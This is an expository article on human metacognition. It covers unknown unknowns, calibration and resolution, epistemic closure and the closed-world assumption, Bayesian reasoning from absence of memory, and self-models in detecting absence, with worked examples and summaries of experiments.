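# Metacognitive monitoring and epistemic closure: how people know what they do not know, and why that knowledge fails

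## What is it to know that you do not know something?

Metacognition is people's knowledge of their own thinking and the use they make of that knowledge. It includes the ability to recognise one's own ignorance. If asked for the telephone number of the largest bakery in Ulaanbaatar, most people can say immediately that they do not know it, without running through any numbers. If asked for the capital of Australia, many of the same people will answer Sydney without noticing that they do not know. The capital is Canberra. Koriat (2015), in *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making*, counts this among the "deceptive" questions, which bring mostly wrong information to mind. In American general-knowledge norms from 2012, 30% of people thought the capital of Afghanistan was Baghdad rather than Kabul, according to Discover's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980–2012*.

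Nobody who wants to ring the bakery will dial a number from imagination; they will look it up. The person who says Sydney has no reason to look anything up. Something that a person does not know, and is aware of not knowing, is a known unknown. Something that a person does not know, and is unaware of not knowing, is an unknown unknown. Whether a gap ends up as one or the other depends largely on monitoring, which is a person's assessment of their own knowledge, memory or reasoning while using it. (People sometimes go further and treat a blank in memory as evidence about the world, as when someone concludes that no war broke out yesterday because they have heard of none. That step needs a further assumption, "if it were so, I would know", which goes by the name of epistemic closure in what follows. It resembles what computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, that whatever is not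 known to be true is false. Epistemologists normally use "epistemic closure" for something else: the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, knows the second as well.)

*Metacognition in psychology*, by Norman, Pfuhl and colleagues, traces the idea to Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates says he is wiser than a man with a reputation for wisdom only in that he does not think he knows what he does not know. Experiments on the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer one cannot recall is still in memory, began in 1965, when the psychologist J. T. Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. Whenever they could not recall an answer, he had them predict whether they would recognize it in a multiple-choice list. Their predictions correlated with their later success. Hart thought people could inspect their memory directly. Most researchers no longer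 believe this, but they still use his method. The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A two-by-two table is the usual way to set out the possibilities. The psychologist Michael Smithson bases his, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, on a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin. One side separates what a person knows from what they do not know, and the other separates what they are aware of from what they are not. The examples below concern a couple making their home safe for a newborn baby. Three come from Dunning's *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), and the fourth, about pan handles, fills a cell that Dunning sets aside.

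| | The parents know it | The parents do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **They are aware of this** | *Known known:* stairs need a gate | *Known unknown:* do electrical outlets need covers? |
| **They are unaware of this** | *Unknown known:* they always turn pan handles away from the edge of the stove, but from habit, and would never list it as a precaution | *Unknown unknown:* the cord of a window blind can strangle a baby |

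Unknown knowns are things people know without realising that they know them. The term sounds contradictory and causes some confusion. Most examples are skills and habits, but an answer that a person cannot recall, denies knowing and then recognises in a list arguably counts too.

The table simplifies Kerwin's account. Kerwin's *None too solid* (1993) lists six kinds of ignorance: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, tacit knowing (unknown knowns), taboo, denial and error, meaning things we think we know but do not. The table has no separate cell for error, so the Sydney example shares a cell with the window blind. This grouping is defensible because in both cases someone does not know something and is unaware of it. Dunning's term "meta-ignorance", for ignorance of one's own ignorance, also covers both. The distinction is still useful because monitoring fails for different reasons in each.

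A person with a false belief has considered the question, and the answer that comes to mind feels like knowledge. Smithson calls this a false conviction. It can concern a simple fact, such as whether a tomato is botanically a fruit, or one's own competence, as when someone is sure they understand compound interest until they have to explain it. Monitoring does operate here, but on misleading material. Because the person has a belief to test, the remedies are fairly obvious. They can check it against another source, demand a higher standard of proof, or try to explain it to a novice.

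By contrast, the parents who have never thought about blind cords have not searched their memories, so they have neither found an answer nor noticed that they lack one. Telling them to be less sure of their beliefs about blind cords would be useless, because they have none. They will consider the question only if somebody raises it or an accident happens. Smithson mainly suggests spending time with people whose knowledge differs from one's own, and he adds that most of us instead choose friends who share our beliefs and therefore our blind spots.

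The two often occur together. Once Dunning's couple have dealt with the outlets, they bring the baby home confident that the house is safe. They hold this false belief because other dangers never occurred to them. So a person can have a clear and confident opinion about a whole (the house, the plan, the diagnosis) because they have not thought of some of its parts.

Smithson also points out that it matters who is attributing the ignorance to whom. I can say that you have an unknown unknown, and name it. I cannot do the same for myself in the present tense. If it is a false belief, I would have to say that I believe Sydney to be the capital and that this is false, which makes no sense on the ordinary meaning of "believe". If it is a matter I have never considered, then in naming it I have considered it, and it has become a known unknown. I may still say, quite reasonably, that I must have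 *some* unknown unknowns; what I cannot do is give a current example. (Logicians who study unawareness have worked on what such general admissions can amount to.)

### Monitoring and control

To explain how people recognise a known unknown, most researchers use the framework that Nelson and Narens set out in *Metamemory* (1990). It divides thinking into an object level, where people remember, learn and reason, and a meta level, which holds a model of what is happening at the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta level and changes its model, while control passes instructions down to start, continue or stop an activity.

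Nelson and Narens do not assume that a monitoring report, such as "I know this one," accurately describes what is in memory. They compare studying these reports to studying a telescope to find out both what it shows correctly and how it distorts. A distorted report still matters because the person will act on it.

Suppose a student is asked to name the capital of Australia in an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers but not for blanks.

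On reading the question, the student very quickly gets a feeling of knowing, before any answer comes to mind. For the question about the bakery in Ulaanbaatar, this feeling would be so weak that the student wouldn't start a search. The question about Australia feels promising, so the student starts to search. On Nelson and Narens's account, the student deliberately chooses cues, for instance by thinking back to the last time the subject came up or by going through the alphabet for a first letter. The search then runs automatically.

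If nothing comes to mind, the student has to decide whether the mark is worth more time and whether the feeling of knowing is still strong enough to justify it. If so, they try another cue. Otherwise, they leave a blank. This part of the account is supported by evidence that, when people end up giving no answer, they take longer to give up on questions where their feeling of knowing is stronger.

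Suppose instead that "Sydney" comes to mind. The student compares their confidence in it with a threshold, which the penalty for errors may well have raised. If their confidence falls short, they search for a better answer, and if they find none, they may lower the threshold and write Sydney after all. More likely, their confidence meets the threshold at the first attempt, and the student writes Sydney down and moves on.

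No step in the loop has broken down in this last outcome. The student had a feeling of knowing, searched, found a candidate, checked it and answered. They could compare Sydney with anything else they remembered, but they had no access to the fact. Nelson and Narens use this example to explain that the feeling of knowing is sometimes mistaken because people retrieve the wrong thing and judge by that. They also report that college students typically have a stronger feeling of knowing for questions they have answered wrongly than for questions they could not answer, although they do no better on the wrongly answered questions in a later recognition test.

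Because control depends on monitoring, errors in one turn into errors in the other. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people studied a list at their own pace, with instructions to stay on each item until they were sure they would get it right. On the test they recalled 49%. They had stopped because they judged that they were ready, and about half the time they were not. (Each item came up for study only once, so this may flatter or malign what students achieve over several sessions.)

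The influence also runs the other way, because people judge their own memory partly by how hard they have to work. Koriat describes an experiment in which items on a list were worth either one or three points. Learners spent longer on the three-point items and thought they were more likely to remember them. Among items of equal value, though, the longer they had spent on one, the less likely they thought they were to recall it. They seem to have taken their own effort as a sign of difficulty. Similarly, a long and fruitless search for the answer to an exam question may be what convinces the student that they do not know it.

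### Calibration, resolution and gamma

"How good is this person at monitoring?" turns out to be two questions. One concerns calibration, the match between stated confidence and the proportion of answers that are correct. The other concerns resolution, how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from the wrong ones. (The literature has several names for resolution, among them sensitivity, discrimination and relative accuracy.)

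In an invented quiz, Marta, Piet and Joan give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, and each states how likely each answer is to be right.

| Question | Answer | Marta | Piet | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | right | 60% | 100% | 70% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 100% | 65% |
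| 7 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 55% |
| 8 | right | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 15% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 10% |

Marta's calibration is perfect, since she says 60% and 60% of her answers are right. But she has no resolution, and could not tell you which four answers to check. Piet has perfect resolution, since he gives every right answer a higher figure than every wrong one. His calibration is very poor, though. His average confidence is 96%, and the answers he rates at 90% are all wrong. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, give similar cases to show that a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Nelson and Narens mention an experiment with roughly Piet's pattern of good ordering and overconfidence. Joan is more like most people. Her average confidence is 60%, so she is well calibrated overall, and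 her confidence is a useful but imperfect guide to which answers are right, with one bad mistake at question 2.

The difference matters for control. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, observe that in an exam with penalties, a student with perfect resolution can submit every right answer and withhold every wrong one. To do so, the student must choose the right confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a wrong one loses one, and a blank scores nothing, so that answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Marta and Piet, taking their own confidence figures at face value, both answer everything and score 2. Joan leaves out the last three and scores 3. Piet could have scored 6 by withholding the answers he rated at 90%, but he would have needed to know that this rating meant they were wrong.

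The usual measure of resolution is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, which compares each right answer with each wrong one. A pair is concordant if the right answer has the higher confidence and discordant if the wrong one does; ties are excluded. Gamma is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by their sum, so it ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relation.

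Joan's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. She was more confident in her wrong answer to question 2 than in five of her right answers, and more confident in her wrong answer to question 7 than in one. That gives 6 discordant pairs and 18 concordant ones, so her gamma is (18 − 6) / 24 = 0.5. Piet's gamma is 1, and Marta's is undefined because all her pairs are ties, which makes the formula 0/0.

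Ties are a more general weakness of the measure. If Joan had only been able to say "sure" (50% or more) or "unsure", half of her 24 pairs would be ties, leaving 10 concordant and 2 discordant, and her gamma would rise to 0.67 with no change in what she knew about herself. Higham and Higham show the same inflation in a larger invented data set. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, raise the related objection that gamma shifts with a person's general readiness to express high or low confidence, so two groups may seem to differ in resolution when they differ only in that readiness. They prefer measures from signal detection theory, which try to separate how well a person discriminates from how readily they say yes. Gamma is still common, and small differences in it between groups are somewhat suspect.

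Calibration and resolution have a further limit that no change of formula would remove, because both measure confidence only in answers to questions somebody has asked. They can reveal the overconfidence of the student who is sure the answer is Sydney. But the couple with the newborn would get full marks on stair gates and electrical outlets, and their ignorance about the blind cord would go undetected unless the experimenter had thought to ask about it.

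## When does finding nothing in memory show that there is nothing to find?

At a party, the host asks John whether he has met a certain guest before. John looks at her and says "no" rather than "I don't know", although his only evidence is that he doesn't remember meeting her. If the host had asked him for the telephone number of the largest bakery in Ulaanbaatar, he would also have found nothing in his memory, but he would not have concluded that the bakery has no telephone.

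John treats the two blanks differently because he assumes he would remember the guest if he had met her, but makes no such assumption about Mongolian bakeries. His assumption about the guest is a case of epistemic closure. This sense of the term dates back at least to *'Knowing whether', 'Knowing who', and epistemic closure* (1988), by the linguist Benoît de Cornulier.

### Two definitions of "knowing whether"

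De Cornulier gave two definitions of what it is for John to know *whether* some statement P is true. The psychologist Matan Mazor, in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, applies them to perception and memory:

- Symmetrical definition: if P is true, John knows that P; and if P is false, John knows that P is false.
- Dissymmetrical definition: if P is true, John knows that P; and John knows that he would know it.

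The symmetrical definition suits questions where evidence can turn up for either answer. Mazor's example is whether it is 3pm yet. John can answer this without any beliefs about his own mind, because he can see from his phone whether the time is before 3pm, such as 2:30, or after it, such as 3:30.

"I have met this person before" is another matter. If it is true, John may have a memory of the meeting. If it is false, he will not have a memory of *not* meeting her, because nobody keeps a record of all the people they failed to meet. Occasionally there is positive evidence for the negative answer (the guest might mention that she landed in the country for the first time this morning), but usually there is none. So John can get to "no" only by the dissymmetrical route:

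1. If I had met her, I would remember it.
2. I do not remember it.
3. So I have not met her.

The argument is valid, so its soundness depends mainly on line 1, which is about John rather than the guest. Line 2 also requires some monitoring, because John has to notice that he has drawn a blank. The student who answers "Sydney" never notices one. De Cornulier's definition requires John to *know* line 1, but in practice people often just assume it. If that assumption is wrong, the argument is still valid but has a false premise.

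The epistemologists' principle of the same name, that knowledge extends to whatever one knows it to entail, is a different thesis. Fred Dretske's well-known counterexample is a visitor to a zoo who knows that the animal in the pen is a zebra. If it is a zebra, then it is not a mule painted with stripes; but does the visitor, who has checked nothing, know that it is not a painted mule? Dretske thought not. Robert Nozick also rejected the principle, though most epistemologists, according to Alspector-Kelly, in *Against Knowledge Closure*, keep it. The five studies in *An Open and Shut Case* suggest that ordinary people are ambivalent, and that they do not treat knowledge gained by inference as closed in this way. The entailment principle concerns what follows from the things John knows, while de Cornulier's closure concerns what he may conclude from *not* knowing something. They do touch at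 one point: John's step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is itself an entailment, so someone who rejects the philosophers' principle might grant him the premises and still ask whether he knows the conclusion. (The phrase has a political use too, for closed systems of belief.)

### The closed-world assumption

Computer scientists met the same problem in the 1970s. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database that lists the flights that exist and the cities they connect. Someone who finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse will conclude that it does not. In ordinary logic, the missing entry alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

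Reiter gives a small example with four teachers, three students and a list of four facts about who teaches whom. The list shows two of the teachers teaching student B. Anyone reading it would conclude that the other two do not teach B, but this does not follow from the four facts by ordinary logic. To make it follow, someone would have to add the eight negative facts, and in a database of realistic size the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption makes those entries unnecessary by treating anything one cannot prove from the database as false. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, turned a version of this assumption into a rule for evaluating queries: infer not-P once every possible proof of P has failed.

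The closed-world assumption requires, in Reiter's words, that "there are no gaps in our knowledge". If the school secretary is unsure whether a certain teacher has a certain student, leaving the entry out amounts to answering no. The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose John knows that he has met one of a pair of twins, Anna or Beth, but not which. He cannot establish that he has met Anna, so by the assumption he has not. The same reasoning implies that he has not met Beth, which contradicts his knowledge that he has met one of them. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up only of Horn clauses, a logical form that excludes entries such as "one or the other".

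An airline can make the closed-world assumption true of its flights by entering all of them. John can't make his memory complete in this way, so "I would remember it" is at best very likely to be true for him, and it is useful to ask how likely.

### How much a blank is worth

Let *p* be the probability, before John consults his memory, that he has met the guest. Let *h* be the chance that he would remember her if he had. Leave false memories aside for the moment. There are two ways for John to arrive at a blank: he never met her, which has probability 1 − *p*, or he met her and forgot, which has probability *p*(1 − *h*). The probability that he never met her, given the blank, is the share of the total that comes from never having met:

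P(never met | blank) = (1 − *p*) / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *h*)]

This is Bayes' theorem. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) applies it to negative results in general, such as a drug trial that finds no side effects.

Suppose John has met half of the 200 guests, so *p* is 0.5. If his memory for faces is excellent and *h* is 0.95, he recognises 95 of the 100 he has met. He draws a blank on the other 5 and on the 100 strangers. Of those 105 people, 100 are strangers, so a blank makes it about 95% likely that he has never met the person. If *h* is only 0.3, he recognises 30 guests and draws a blank on 170, including 70 he has met. A blank now makes it about 59% likely that he has never met the person, which is not much higher than the 50% he started with.

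If *h* is 0.3 but John believes it is 0.95, he will tell 170 guests, with 95% confidence, that they have never met, and he will be wrong about 70 of them. Both the size and direction of his error are predictable: he is overconfident by about 36 percentage points, and all his mistakes are denials of meetings that took place. Under the formula, he can't tell which of the 170 he is more likely to be wrong about, because a forgotten meeting and one that never happened both leave him with no memory.

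How much harm this does depends on *p*:

| Chance that John has met the person | His confidence that he has not, believing *h* = 0.95 | Correct figure, with *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 59% |
| 90% | 69% | 14% |

John can be badly wrong about his memory of strangers in a foreign city and rarely suffer for it. The bottom row might represent a neighbour from his own street, where he leans towards "never met" even though the odds are about six to one that they have met.

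The two cases from the beginning are the extremes of the formula. If *h* is 1, finding nothing in memory proves that there is nothing to find, and John may reason like the airline. If *h* is 0, finding nothing leaves the probability unchanged, which is why nobody concludes anything about the bakery's telephone.

Allowing for false memories changes little. If John also "recognises" one stranger in ten, the probability that he has never met someone he doesn't recognise falls from 59% to 56%. Recognising someone would be stronger evidence, giving a 75% probability that he has met them. Hahn and colleagues show that, with a 50% prior, positive evidence is stronger than negative evidence whenever a test performs better than chance overall and is better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting what is there. They argue that many clinical and psychological tests are like this. Memory is too, as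 long as forgetting is more common than false memory.

### What people do with a blank

People seem to roughly understand all this. In *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning*, Collins collected about 60 answers from four people to everyday questions, such as when they first drank beer, and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind each answer. Some inferences drew on what people knew about their own knowledge. The most common of these had the same form as John's argument, and Collins called it the lack-of-knowledge inference.

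One respondent, JB, thought that the Nile was longer than the Mekong. Asked why, he recalled a book about rivers from junior high school that included the Amazon, the Nile and other big, long and important rivers, but not the Mekong. On Collins's reconstruction, JB knew that the great rivers he had read about were long and concluded that he would know if the Mekong were too. Since he did not know that it was, he inferred that it was probably not extremely long. He then wondered whether the book gave "just an American view", from a time when Southeast Asia did not seem important to Americans.

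In terms of the formula, JB started with a high *h* and then found a reason to lower it. He was right to lower it, because the Mekong runs for more than 4,000 kilometres and is one of the longest rivers in the world. The Nile is longer, so his conclusion was true, but he reached it through a doubtful step.

Collins lists seven conditions that strengthen the inference, using the example of someone who concludes that Henry Kissinger is not six foot six because they would have heard if he were. Two concern importance. People are more likely to know such a thing about Kissinger than about a less prominent senator, and they would be more likely to know if he were missing a leg than if he were very tall. Four concern how much the person already knows about Kissinger, his appearance, people's heights, and which other politicians are tall. All six affect *h*. The seventh is how improbable the thing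 is, which affects both *p* and *h*. A height of seven foot two is less likely than six foot six, so *p* is lower, and more likely to attract comment, so *h* is higher.

Collins drew these conditions from his own analysis of a few dozen answers. Gentner and Collins (1981) tested some of them experimentally in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*. They had also noticed the same two themes, importance and expertise, in further interviews. A man who was certain that he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon explained that it was "not something that one would forget", and added that he did remember seeing Kennedy and Johnson in person.

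Because it is hard to manipulate what people know about their own lives, Gentner and Collins asked them about fictional characters. Fourteen undergraduates read versions of ten short scenarios and rated how likely various things were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one version, somebody had seen an oriole and a starling, and participants rated how likely it was that the person had also seen a robin. In another, a niece remembered seeing an oriole and a starling but did not remember ever seeing a robin, and they rated how likely it was that she had seen one and forgotten. Some participants read that the niece knew a lot about birds, and others that she was five and knew very little. Each scenario also had a less memorable target, such as a wren instead of a robin.

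| Average rating | Nothing said about memory | The character does not remember it |
|---|---|---|
| Important target (robin) | 2.39 | −0.97 |
| Less important target (wren) | 0.12 | −0.59 |

Failing to remember an event made it seem less likely, and the drop was much larger for important targets (3.36 points) than for less important ones (0.71). Participants also gave lower ratings when an expert could not remember something (−1.46 on average) than when a novice could not (−0.10).

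As a rough check, if we treat the scale as running from 0% to 100% and solve the formula for *h*, the averages imply that participants gave the characters about a 76% chance of remembering an important thing and 25% for a less important one, and about 67% for experts and 43% for novices. The ratings are not really probabilities, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that ratings for the important targets did not fall further merely because they had started higher. If *h* had been the same for both birds, the robin's rating would have stayed clearly above the wren's. Instead it ended slightly lower (−0.97 versus −0.59), although the difference was not statistically significant.

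The experiment is limited because it had only fourteen students, and they were judging other people's memories. The wording of the question about the forgetful niece, whether she had seen a robin "and just forgets seeing it", may also by itself have made a yes sound far-fetched.

Another experiment in the same paper examined how people judge expertise when nobody has told them who is an expert. Gentner and Collins suspected that people go by how much comes to mind. On this view, someone who can recall five animals from a visit to the zoo, but no elephant, should be surer that there was no elephant than someone who can recall only two. Fourteen other students rated five scenarios of this kind. Lack of memory again lowered the ratings, from 1.73 to 0.76 on average, and again did so more for important targets. But the number of items remembered had the opposite effect to the one predicted. The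 character's failure to remember the target lowered the average rating from 1.66 to 0.34 when the character recalled two items, but only from 1.81 to 1.18 when the character recalled five.

Perhaps the students knew that recalling five animals can make it harder to recall a sixth. Gentner and Collins thought it more likely that the longer lists led them to think about the zoo (if it has all these animals, it surely has an elephant) rather than about what the character could be expected to remember. Either way, the result is some evidence against one proposal on Collins's list, that people will be surer the more similar cases they have stored. It also doesn't show how John arrives at an *h* for himself, which is a question for experiments on people's models of their own minds.

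In at least some real settings, not having heard of something is informative because people are more likely to have heard of important things. In *A little learning is a dangerous thing*, Frosch, Beaman and McCloy (2007) had people compare the wealth of named individuals. Participants relied on whether they recognised the names, and they were more accurate when they recognised only some of the names than when they recognised all of them. Presumably people are more likely to have heard of the very rich.

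### Is this the fallacy of arguing from ignorance?

Logic textbooks have long warned against the argument from ignorance, which John Locke discussed in the seventeenth century. The stock example is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), the philosopher Douglas Walton considered some of these arguments reasonable, while Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst insisted that all of them are fallacies.

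Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply that the textbook examples are inductive arguments which are "not unsound but simply weak". On their view, the argument about ghosts has much the same structure as the argument that a drug is safe because trials have found no side effects. The ghost argument is weaker because no test has much chance of settling whether ghosts exist, whereas a trial has a good chance of detecting any side effects, and because most of us thought ghosts unlikely in the first place. Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small to see from Earth, is the extreme case. As Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) observe in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, we would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it was there, so the lack of evidence should not change our beliefs about it at all.

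An argument from the absence of a denial to the existence of something can also be a good one. A defender of the textbooks could object that the ghost argument takes this form and the drug argument does not, and that John goes from the absence of a memory to the absence of a meeting. Hahn and colleagues respond with the example of a staff picnic. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming, and she tells you that Smith hasn't said he's not. Her answer is no evidence if nobody has replied to her email yet, but if everybody has replied, Smith is coming. In between, your confidence should rise with the number of replies, so closure comes in degrees. A railway timetable is close to fully closed, so if it does not list Hatfield, the train does not stop there.

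They also tested the point on 72 undergraduates, with arguments about a library catalogue, a timetable, hospital notes and newspaper reports. On a scale from 0 to 10, arguments of the picnic type averaged 3.36. This is significantly above zero, but that is not very impressive because zero meant no conviction at all. The differences between topics are more informative. For the library, students were more convinced that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing (6.16) than that it was missing because the catalogue did not say it was there (4.0). A rule that rejected arguments for their form alone could not explain why the pattern changed from topic to topic. In an earlier experiment, they gave 73 people invented dialogues on topical issues. Positive arguments were only slightly more convincing than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27), but the reliability of the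 source made a large difference (5.58 for a reliable source against 3.21 for an unreliable one).

Some philosophers say the ghost argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof, when whoever believes in ghosts should supply the evidence. Hahn and colleagues think that any good reason for a belief, including negative evidence, meets that burden, so we have to know the argument is weak before we can object that it shifts the burden. Adler (1998), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, says the real fallacy is to move from "nobody has proved it false" to "it is possible", and then to "it is reasonable to believe it", which relies on the ambiguity of "possible". He wants to distinguish this from arguments based on absence of evidence.

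If Adler is right, John did not commit the fallacy, because he does not argue that anything is possible. If Oaksford and Hahn are right, he commits it only when his *h* is too low to support the conclusion. I find no version of the charge here that counts against the form of his argument.

 

Later experiments have tested whether people draw these inferences when they should. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two experiments in which participants had to decide whether an event that had not occurred would occur later or never. The less reason they had to expect an absence, the more strongly they took it as evidence that the event would never occur, as a simple Bayesian model predicts.

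Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 undergraduates to judge whether a school pupil, James, should get a place to study mathematics. Some read only a reference saying that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". This lowered their opinion of him when it came from his mathematics teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term. The teacher would have known if James was good at mathematics, and would presumably have mentioned it, so the omission counted against him. Other students read the teacher's remark after a glowing account of James's mathematical ability, and it raised their opinion. The Bayesian model's predictions for individual students correlated with their actual ratings at 0.43, which is respectable for a model with no adjustable parameters but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

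Silence is harder to interpret when the silent person has motives for speaking or staying quiet. Young and colleagues told 325 people about a politician who ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. Participants took the silence as a bad sign for the reforms, more so if the politician was the finance minister than if he was a junior member of parliament who knew little about them. A Bayesian model accounted for 98% of the variation between the eight average ratings. It did less well with an office scandal, in which Keith would not say whether his colleague Carl had misbehaved. If Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence should have cleared Carl most convincingly when the two worked together every day, since Keith would have known of any misconduct and been glad to report it. Participants were instead more inclined to clear Carl when Keith rarely saw him. Young and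 colleagues suspect that participants also allowed for loyalty between coworkers, but the researchers had not found a version of the model that produced this result.

People also go wrong when motives play no part. In the seven experiments of *Sense-making under ignorance*, participants had to choose between explanations, such as possible causes of a set of symptoms, without knowing whether a piece of evidence that would have helped them decide was present. Many guessed whether it was present instead of leaving it out. They based the guess on how common such evidence is in general, even when this was irrelevant, and then reasoned from the guess as though it were an observation.

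## What must people know about their own minds to notice an absence?

When John says "no" at the party, he relies on the premise that he would remember the guest if he had met her. Nobody told him this, and he would probably struggle to explain how he knows it. Mazor thinks such premises come from a self-model, a simplified internal description of one's own perception, attention and memory. People use it to predict what they would notice or remember. On this view, nobody can conclude that something is absent without a self-model.

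Mazor gives the example of a shopper looking for durian, a tropical fruit with a notoriously strong smell. The shopper reaches the fruit aisle, smells nothing, and suspects that the shop has no durians, but something might be wrong with their nose. They sniff a mandarin, find that they can smell it, and become surer that there are no durians. They have learned only that their sense of smell works, not anything new about what the shop stocks, but they needed to know this to infer from the missing smell that the durians were absent.

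People rarely go through these steps deliberately. If someone asked how you know that there is no glass of water on your desk, you would probably reply that you can see there isn't. According to Mazor, you know because you see no glass and believe you would see one if it were there. You don't have to be able to put that belief into words. People can't describe the brain's model of the body either, though it lets them anticipate the sound of their own voice. Mazor expects the self-model, like the body model, to also yield predictions about situations the person has never met and to leave out a lot of detail.

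The claim is testable because a simplified model will be wrong in places. Where people are wrong about their own minds, they should make corresponding errors about absences, and their judgments about things that are present should be less affected.

### Detecting a faint pattern

In a typical detection experiment, people look at a patch of visual noise and say whether it contains a faint pattern. The high-threshold model, from the early 1950s, describes their answers with two numbers. If the pattern is there, they detect it with probability *d* and say yes. If they detect nothing, they guess, and say yes with probability *g*. So:

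P(yes, when the pattern is there) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*

P(no, when it is not there) = 1 − *g*

The second line does not contain *d*. In the model, people cannot detect that the pattern is missing, however sharp their eyes are. They can only decide what to say when they have detected nothing, and they need to know *d* to decide well.

Suppose the pattern appears on 80 of 100 trials and the other 20 are empty. A participant with a *d* of 0.9 misses the pattern only 8 times, so when she sees nothing she should say no. With a *d* of 0.6, she misses it 32 times, so she should say yes every time. Her answer should depend on how good she is at seeing the pattern, just as John's should depend on his memory for faces.

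Most researchers have dropped this model in favor of signal detection theory because people have graded impressions even of very faint stimuli. In signal detection theory, every trial yields some amount of evidence for the pattern, and people say yes if the evidence exceeds a level they have set, called the criterion. The further the evidence lies from the criterion, in either direction, the more confident they are.

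On empty trials, the evidence clusters around a low value. On trials with a pattern, it is higher on average but also more spread out, because the pattern is easier to detect on some trials than on others. In one of Mazor's simulations, the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on empty trials, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 on trials with a pattern. If both kinds of trial are equally common, a criterion of about 1.4 gives the most correct answers. The evidence is then more than 3 units above the criterion on about 16% of trials with a pattern, but more than 3 units below it on only about 6% of empty trials. People should therefore be very sure that they saw something more often than they are very sure that there was nothing to see.

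In experiments, people are slower and less confident when they correctly report that nothing was there than when they correctly report a stimulus. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, suggest that this is because the senses signal only what is present, so people must infer absence from what they would expect to detect. But the lower confidence by itself is weak evidence that people use a model of their own perception, because signal detection theory predicts it from how much the sensory evidence varies, whatever people believe about their eyesight.

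In the attentional blink, people watching a rapid stream of images often miss a target that comes shortly after another one. When researchers hide targets this way instead of making them faint, the difference in confidence between judgments of presence and absence shrinks or even reverses. One explanation is that people can tell when their attention has lapsed but not when their eyes have received a poor signal. If they know they were paying attention, they expect any target to produce strong evidence, so they can raise their criterion for reporting one and treat weak evidence as a clear sign of absence. In Mazor's simulation, an attentive moment might raise the expected evidence from 3 to 4, which puts the best criterion at 2, while a lapse might lower the expected evidence to 2 and the best criterion to 1. Evidence of 0 is then twice as far below the criterion in the attentive moment as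 in the lapse. People who exaggerate the effect of attention would move the criterion too far, which would produce the reversal. The simulation shows only that this explanation could work.

In an experiment reported in *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility* (Schipper and Mazor, 2025), small stimuli were easier to see than big ones, but people believed the opposite. People who reported seeing a stimulus were more confident when it was small, in line with the facts, but those who reported that nothing was there were more confident when the stimulus would have been big, in line with their mistaken belief. The discrepancy shrank as the experiment went on, apparently because people were learning about their own vision. This is what one would expect if confidence in absence depends on a self-model, and it is hard to explain by the spread of the evidence alone.

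### Giving up a search

A red dot among blue dots seems to stand out, and people find it about as fast among eight items as among four. They also notice almost at once when there is no red dot, which is odd because nothing in that display stands out. If the display mixes blue dots with red squares, each extra item makes people slower both to find the red dot and to conclude that it is missing.

People may learn when to stop searching over the hundreds of trials in a normal search experiment. In *Efficient search termination without task experience*, Mazor and Fleming (2022) tested this by giving 1,187 people only twelve trials each. The participants did not know that the first four trials never contained the red dot they were looking for, so they had to decide when to give up before they had ever found it.

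| Other items in the display | Extra time per item, dot absent (trials 1–4) | Extra time per item, dot present (trials 5–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 0.2 ms | 3.9 ms |
| Blue dots and red squares | 18.4 ms | 12.5 ms |

People already knew when to stop searching. Even on the first trial, extra items slowed them down in the hard search but not in the easy one. They had practised by looking for a rotated T among rotated Ls, but always with three items and no colours to guide them, so the practice is unlikely to have taught them this.

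A second experiment, with 887 people, replaced the easy search with one for a red dot among red squares. From the start, people again gave up sooner than in a hard search, including those who said they had never taken part in a similar experiment. Afterwards, participants ranked the displays by difficulty. Eighty-three wrongly ranked the dot as harder to find among squares than in the mixed display. Yet on trials without a dot, each extra item had slowed these people by about 12 ms less in the easier search. If they were using knowledge of their own attention, they could not report it.

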